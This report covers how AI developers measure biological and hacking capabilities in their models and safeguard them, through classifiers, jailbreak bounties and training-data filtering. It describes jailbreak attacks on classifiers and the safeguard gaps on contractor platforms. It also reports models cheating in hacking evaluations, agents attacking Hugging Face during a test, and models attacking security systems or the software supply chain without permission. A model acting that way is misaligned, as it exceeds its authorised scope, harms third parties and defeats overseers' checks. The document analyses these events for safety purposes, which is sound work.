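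SecureBio combines several sets into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index, which covers skills from diagnosing failed experiments to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards and the index counts refusals against the model. A lower score can therefore mean that a model knows less or only that it answers less, and a jailbreak could expose knowledge that the model withholds. The index is most useful for comparing companies, and Ho and Berg had found few such comparisons because each developer mostly ran its own tests on its own models.

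### Long tasks for agents

A developer can also test a model as an agent by giving it tools and a long task, which is closer to how a capable user would use it. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks developed with SecureBio and the contractors Deloitte and Signature Science. It considers a score above 0.80 on these tasks notable, and it compares scores on the Virology Capabilities Test with the human experts' average of 22.1%. The results below come from the Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 system cards.

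| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| First long virology task | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

(Mythos 5.1 took an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Mythos 5 scored 59%.)

These scores have barely changed since April, although Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that Mythos 5 was significantly more capable than Mythos Preview. The tests no longer distinguish between the company's best models. Some of the remaining differences in scores have little to do with biology. For example, Mythos 5 lost points on the long tasks because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn credit.

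Anthropic uses another SecureBio test to measure whether a model can design DNA orders that get past DNA manufacturers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic scoring can pass designs that wouldn't work and fail others that might. An easily missed change between June and September also raised the standard for "high concern" from success with one target to success with all ten. The change didn't affect these results because neither model reached even the low-concern standard.

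Other tests involve specialised biological software. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe two that SecureBio built, ABC-Bench and ABLE. They report that agents can use AI protein-design tools effectively but apply their knowledge inconsistently across a design task with many steps.

Anthropic also works with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that has set the same sequence-design problem to 57 skilled people since 2018. Mythos Preview did better on average than three-quarters of them, and one of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a better design than the best person's. The company has never published the data, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic regards skill at sequence design as necessary but far from sufficient for designing dangerous new agents.

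### Experts who try to misuse the model

In red-teaming, people try to get harmful results from a model. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview this way with more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers. They worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. A 3 meant using the model was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert.

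Anthropic treated a median expert score of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1, and the median was 2. It would have considered CB-2 plausible if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. The experts found that the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. But it tended to propose complicated designs when simpler ones would have worked better, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated bad ideas without challenging them. Several experts thought it helped most in areas where the user knew least, but one warned that people may just find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field. If so, beginners will tend to overrate the model's help, and tests that rely on their ratings will tend to overstate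 it too.

### Trials on paper

An uplift trial gives some participants the model and others only the internet, then compares their work. Early trials using written tasks found little benefit from the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises a 100-participant trial by OpenAI, in which GPT-4 gave at most a small and statistically insignificant advantage. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a model.

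By 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

Anthropic set a harder task to test Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult piece of published virology. Graders used a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The average in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5 was 5.6.

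Mythos Preview's advantage over the internet alone was statistically significant. The differences between models are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With about ten people in a group, a difference of one failure may be chance, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 was only slightly larger than that. Every plan would have failed as written, since even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in this trial that only an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

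Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times as an agent, without a biologist, and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who had its help. Five attempts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the PhD biologists added little, at least on a written task.

The trials for CB-2 had to involve something new. Ten biologists each used Mythos Preview to write a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, and all of their plans had critical gaps.

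The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a harmless task, protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Defensive tasks like this let testers measure rare expertise without asking anyone to design a weapon. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that similar work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

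When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The model seems to have removed most of the specialists' advantage, but every team in both rounds had the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been without it.

### Trials in a laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people carried out basic procedures in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign that Claude improved their performance, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought.

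In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automated screening that normally blocks dangerous requests. The others had only the internet. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

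*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who used the internet without AI. So few people finished that the trial is weak evidence either way, though it is sometimes taken to show that AI doesn't help beginners. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

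The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect but excludes a fivefold increase.

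On eight sets of computer-based tasks, by contrast, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than an internet-only group, according to a 2026 study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The gap between computer and laboratory results exists partly because a question set supplies a precise question written by an expert and records the model's best answer, while a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry it out by hand. On a task that required analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, and people who used them chose the right materials about as often as people who didn't.

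Many participants also used the models poorly. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show manual techniques. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the group without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

A written trial avoids these difficulties because graders mark the plan and nobody has to make it work. Anthropic's virology trial also differed in its participants, who were trained biologists, so it measured how much the model helps people with that training.

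The danger could be greater than the laboratory trial's results indicate. Participants had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could take longer. The models are also more than a year old now, and GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was available only for the last two weeks. However, participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

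### Doubts about the evidence

Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies in June 2025 and found no published information on biological testing from four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Even published results could be impossible to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic's threshold for serious concern was five times the internet group's score of 25%, which comes to 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether the scale went that high.

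Ho and Berg accepted that companies must keep some details secret, but doubted that this explained every omission. Developers also have a reason to under-report, since a worrying result means more restrictions on their product. The tests also didn't show whether an attacker could get a laboratory or learn to work in one. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

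Developers have since addressed some of these problems. Anthropic's 2026 system cards give the size of most groups, the rating scales and the results that would count as notable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the Active Site trial, which provided some of the missing physical evidence. Anthropic now pairs biologists with skilled users of language models, so poor prompting is less likely to hide what a model can do. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, it had some of its STEM fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model. Anthropic reports that the model contributed substantially to the design but the plans were only marginally feasible.

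In other ways the evidence has become weaker as the models have improved. The finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends mainly on experts' opinion that it lacks originality and judgement, and no automatic test measures either. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it was as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts who had also tried Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower, even though Anthropic thinks it is modestly more capable. When ratings are this inconsistent, a real improvement could easily go unnoticed.

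Control groups have also become rare. Among the biological trials in the three Mythos system cards, only the virology trial in April reports a control group that had only the internet. The later exercises can show that people do well with the model, but not how much the model helped. Anthropic also can't check the designs in a laboratory before launch, so the graders are judging whether a plan looks as if it would work.

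Some of the computer tests probably understate what the models can do. In the standard version of Dyno's design problem, a model gets two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This roughly matches the two to three hours that people get, but an attacker has no reason to stop after two hours. When Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied graded earlier attempts, Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure. The test doesn't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the graded attempts, but a patient attacker could have either.

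On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace a world-leading specialist. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it published no independent assessment of its conclusion on CB-2. Outside companies did help with parts of the biological testing, and METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research.

In a report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, SecureBio described how such a check could work. The assessor would see all the unpublished data behind the decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. It could do this without releasing the dangerous details, which are developers' best reason for keeping their results private.

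## Blocking biological misuse in a released model

Suppose someone asks a public AI model why the virus they are growing in a laboratory keeps dying. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask this in the same words. The developer can't see the laboratory, so it has to act on the words. It can train the model to refuse, screen the conversation with a classifier (a smaller automated system that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers), hand the question to a weaker model, check suspicious conversations afterwards, and close the account. Each of these measures lets some attackers through and hinders some researchers.

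Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) describes such a system in detail. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the company's name for the stronger protections it gave Claude Opus 4, which it released that month. Anthropic assumes that an attacker without expertise needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it tries to make such sustained help hard to get. It doesn't claim to stop every dangerous answer, and it admits that an attacker who needed only a little help would face weaker protection.

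### Refusals and jailbreaks

Refusal training is the layer that takes the least computing to run. It adds none, because the model has to process the request anyway. It stops people who ask openly and then give up, but it does badly against jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that widely known jailbreaks defeated the refusals of most models then available. Newer models withstand jailbreaks better but still sometimes fail.

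Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most questions in a subject. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because an attacker may need many answers, and a universal jailbreak that gets the first will probably get most of the others too. If refusals were random and a model refused half of such requests, an attacker who needed 30 answers and couldn't retry would have about a one in a billion chance of getting them all.

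### A classifier on questions and answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much classifiers add to a model's own refusals, using jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, fewer than 5% did, and Anthropic's announcement of the research put the figure at 4.4%. These figures don't measure a biological attacker's chance of success, because the classifiers in this test covered chemical weapons and the attempts were fixed, whereas a person would adapt after failing.

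To build the classifiers, the researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards then produced example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded the examples, disguised some as jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and train again. One classifier checked the request. Another estimated, at each step as the model wrote its answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off if the estimate passed a set limit.

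Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to break an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to have managed it, but had benefited from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

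In a later public contest, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got past the classifiers on all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. So a skilled and persistent person can beat a classifier, but those four had automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a real attacker without expertise would lack.

Jailbreaks often make a model less useful as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

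The original classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A competitor without classifiers avoids both burdens. The classifiers could also miss answers that look harmless on their own but are dangerous as replies to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that scores the answer together with the question. It worked better but needed 50% more computing than the original classifiers, so they added a lighter first check that passed only about 10% of traffic on to it.

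In the final version, the first check requires almost no extra computation. A model produces internal numbers as it writes an answer. The check, called a linear probe, multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over a run of tokens so that one odd word wouldn't get a whole answer flagged as harmful.

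| System | Serious breaches per million attempts | Computing cost (single classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 18.7 | about 0.67 |
| Single classifier for both together | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a costlier one | 8.8 | about 0.19 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | lowest of the four | less than 0.025 |

A serious breach here is a jailbreak that got usable answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The cost savings are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found only two serious breaches of the single classifier in 226,000 attempts. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be due to chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools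 and much effort. Nobody found one for the final system in 1,700 hours of testing, and that system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 10 million sessions are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A slower second check examines only the flagged sessions. It confirms 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless ones.

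| Invented example | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 499,995 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 500 |

After the first check, only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take 20 people a year. After the second check, one alarm in seven is real, and one person could review them all in little more than a week. The developer also runs the slow check on only 5% of its traffic. However, it misses 14 attackers instead of five.

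The example generously assumes that the second check can easily recognise the remaining harmless sessions. Those sessions already looked dangerous once, and many would come from people who work with viruses. Real systems produce far more false alarms. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a classifier would flag 5,000 of the 10 million sessions, and 98% of its alarms would be false even if it caught all 100 attackers. Such an alarm can justify withholding an answer, but it is much too unreliable to justify closing an account.

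### Fallback, and the cost to biologists

Most of the people a classifier stops are innocent, so a developer has good reason to reduce the harm each false alarm does. One way is fallback, which means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The vaccine researcher with the dying virus then gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't supply the dangerous part of the answer, which will get harder to ensure as the models used for fallback become more capable.

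Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with fallback in June 2026. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards block tasks in high-risk domains, including biology. The biology classifiers covered much more than recipes for known weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls them "draconian" and says they apply to everything biological.

Anthropic had reason to go that far because it thought Mythos 5 might be close to the CB-2 threshold. An expert team's questions would look much like ordinary advanced research, so a filter for known weapons would miss them. Anthropic had already said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that a model at that threshold would need protections on a wider range of uses. It widened Fable's protections before it had concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

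Even the narrower classifiers of 2025 blocked a lot of legitimate virology. In Anthropic's tests before the release of Opus 4, they blocked 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test or the model's answers to them. Anthropic listed this as evidence of good coverage, but the test left out clearly hazardous material, so a virologist with similar questions would not have received most of the answers. Because few of a chatbot's users are virologists, the overall false-alarm rate can be as low as one conversation in 2,000 even if the classifiers block most of what virologists ask.

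Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filter in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions looser biology safeguards on a public model alongside the reworded CB-2 threshold, which makes both changes look like retreats. The narrowing might also have been a sensible correction, depending on how many dangerous requests the narrower filter misses and how many researchers it no longer disrupts.

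Vetted biologists can get access without the blocking. Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, its staff check by hand whether an applicant's organisation is legitimate, follows the company's policies and keeps its systems secure. They continue to monitor approved customers' traffic and watch for stolen credentials. University institutes and drug companies will find it easier to pass these checks than students, or small laboratories in countries whose institutions Anthropic's staff don't know. Each exemption also creates another account that attackers have reason to steal.

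### Later review and account closure

A classifier that runs during a conversation has to be quick. Afterward, the developer can use a slower and more powerful one to look for jailbreaks that got through. By then the user has the answer, so this mainly helps the developer block the same jailbreak next time. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

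Developers can repair a classifier quickly. In one test, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attempts to break its classifiers and divided them by date. It had language models write variations on the older half and trained a new classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days. False alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

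In 2025, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten. At the upper end, that is six days a month, and a patient attacker could save dozens of questions for those days. Mowshowitz adds that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good conversation. Anthropic responds that jailbreaks usually degrade the model, and that it could take more burdensome measures if they were available more often than expected.

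The protection therefore depends on finding jailbreaks before attackers do. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August risk report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at this than the company's own programmes. In October Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the best human entries to its biological bounties since April. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now find more jailbreaks before release, but a capable attacker may be able to build a similar system.

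Closing an account is the last resort. It stops a known offender from trying repeatedly, but a determined attacker can open another account or steal one. It can also be a heavy penalty for a customer whom the developer has misjudged. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this covers every kind of violation, so it reveals almost nothing about biological misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases up to August, describes only one case of misuse of a Fable- or Mythos-class model. That case involved distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. The stronger safeguards may have prevented other misuse, or Anthropic may not have detected it.

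### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI's layers are broadly similar. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a fast classifier that identifies conversations about biology, followed by a slower reasoning model that checks whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI can also ban accounts, and it set up a special access programme for vetted life scientists. The biggest technical difference is that OpenAI's first check sorts conversations by subject, so it sends a lot of harmless biology to the second, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of danger directly. This leaves less for Anthropic's second check to review, but the first can make more serious mistakes.

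Google DeepMind's framework mentions many of the same measures, including safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and bug bounties. It presents them as options for a model that nears a dangerous threshold, so outsiders learn less from it about which measures are in use. Anthropic has published the most about how its classifiers perform. This makes its failures easier to see, but doesn't mean its competitors have fewer.

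### Eleven months without the classifiers

In Anthropic's most serious known failure in this area, its blocking classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to the models, and uses their work in training. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the failure on August 14, 2026, in its second *Risk Report* (2026).

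According to The Next Web, the cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached the people who normally review suspicious conversations. Anyone looking for a problem later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's CB-1 threat model. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, such as red-teaming.

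After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

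This conclusion is plausible, since few people want to build biological weapons and fewer still would become contractors to do it. But Anthropic's staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, even though Anthropic thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover. If 20 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them nearly one time in five. The screening by Sonnet 5 flagged fewer than one transcript for every 100,000 exchanges, and the result depends on how well that model recognises disguised requests.

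In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic said it would keep an inventory of where its models were in use and test whether the safeguards worked consistently across its products. Those checks should have caught the gap, which opened that same month. Anthropic evidently didn't think of the contractor platforms as somewhere misuse could happen, and it now says that its first risk report, in February 2026, left them out.

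Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August the company corrected that rating to "low" because the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", though it had no evidence that anyone had come to harm. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern. He writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

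A second failure occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had taken the model's weights or reached customer data.

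Both failures make the results of jailbreak contests less reassuring. Hundreds of people spent thousands of hours attacking the classifiers, while tens of thousands of contractors were using models that didn't have them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this when it could probably have kept it private, and it says it hopes other developers will check for the same gaps. An outside audit would need to cover every route to a model, including those customers never see.

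### What makers of open-weight models can do

None of these layers works once a developer lets people download the model. The developer can still try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material by removing it from the training data.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on topics relevant to biological weapons. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then ran a classifier on the documents that contained them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

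They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives. Filtering raises the amount of text, computing and skill that an attacker needs, but it isn't permanent protection, because a well-funded team could go further than the researchers did.

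The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. This is a serious limitation now that models routinely search the web and read scientific papers. Filtering helps most against someone who doesn't know what to look for and least against an expert who already has the relevant papers. The models in the study were also small, so the results don't show whether much larger ones would work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in their training data.

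Filtering also limits honest users, and more permanently than a classifier does, because no vetting process can give a biologist access to what the model never learned. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but training a large model twice is expensive.

A developer can also attack its own model before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, after filtering some hazardous material from their training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold. Such a test can underestimate the risk if the attack is weak, and later attackers can use better methods and more computing power.

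## Testing hacking ability and deciding who gets access

To steal a hospital's records, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, build a working exploit for it, and then get from the first machine to the one that holds the records. Testers measure these skills separately because a model can be good at one and poor at another. Anthropic reported, for instance, that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The difference matters when a developer decides what to allow, because defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, while a flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit.

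### What the tests measure

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the main tests, which use known flaws in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program but not its repaired version. In ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, the model must go further and use the flaw to run code of its own choosing, though with the standard protections switched off. ExploitBench leaves those protections on. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for progress.

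Each of these tests covers only part of an attack. To test a whole attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two simulated networks, called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a long chain of steps without help. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, is similar. The results below come from Epoch AI, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

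| Test | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program through a known flaw | Opus 4.6: 74%; Mythos Preview: close to the maximum |
| ExploitGym | Run its own code through a known flaw | Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5 |
| ExploitBench | Do the same with protections on | Astra: 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a whole attack | Opus 4.8: 16.6%; Mythos Preview: 29.2%; Mythos 5: 36.7% |
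| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated network | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 attempts; Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Take over a second network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; earlier models: none |

CyberGym scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow anyone to run code at all, so a model that scores 60% may already be close to the highest possible score.

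A model can also get a perfect score because it has seen the answers. OpenAI worried about this after Astra's result on ExploitBench, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text to do it, so memory can't explain most of its lead.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run real one. AISI notes that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that takes over The Last Ones might be caught within minutes at a large bank. The network of a small hospital with no security staff is probably closer to the simulation.

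Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI found that raising this limit changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. A low score from a test with little computing is therefore weak reassurance, since a criminal gang or a government may use more than the tester did.

Cheating is another problem. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that cheats gets a score it hasn't earned, and may do real damage in the process. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were running ExploitGym at the time. OpenAI then turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attacked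 the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, so both results can be true, but OpenAI's result now looks less general.

Only one of the roughly fifteen tests that Epoch AI collected is explicitly about defence. Developers therefore have much better measurements of how a model could help an attacker than of how it could help a hospital's security team, although decisions about access depend on both.

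### How far ahead Mythos was

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined its tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

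The sceptics missed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for understandable reasons. Some comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Others used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a clear improvement in multi-step attacks, but the model didn't complete Cooling Tower until AISI tested a newer version.

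Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because no public test of that skill could still distinguish between the best models. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. People may have found more flaws mainly because they were searching much harder, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software.

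Some evidence suggests that older models could have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library that programs use to transfer data, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE claims that even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Neither example is conclusive, because curl may have had few flaws left to find, and recognising a flaw is easier once somebody else has found it.

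Mythos Preview's clearer gain is in assessing suspected flaws. It raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better, partly because it could build an exploit to check whether a flaw was real. For a hospital's software supplier with two engineers, this accuracy may be more useful than a longer list of suspected flaws.

Newer results support the view that the models are getting better at discovery as well. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in its scans. But the models may have read about the published flaws in training, and Mozilla's two rounds of scanning may not have cost the same, so these figures don't show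 how much more a new model finds for the same money, which was Epoch AI's question.

### Four ways to release a model

A developer with such a model can let anyone download it, offer it to everyone with hacking requests blocked, give it only to vetted users, or keep it to itself.

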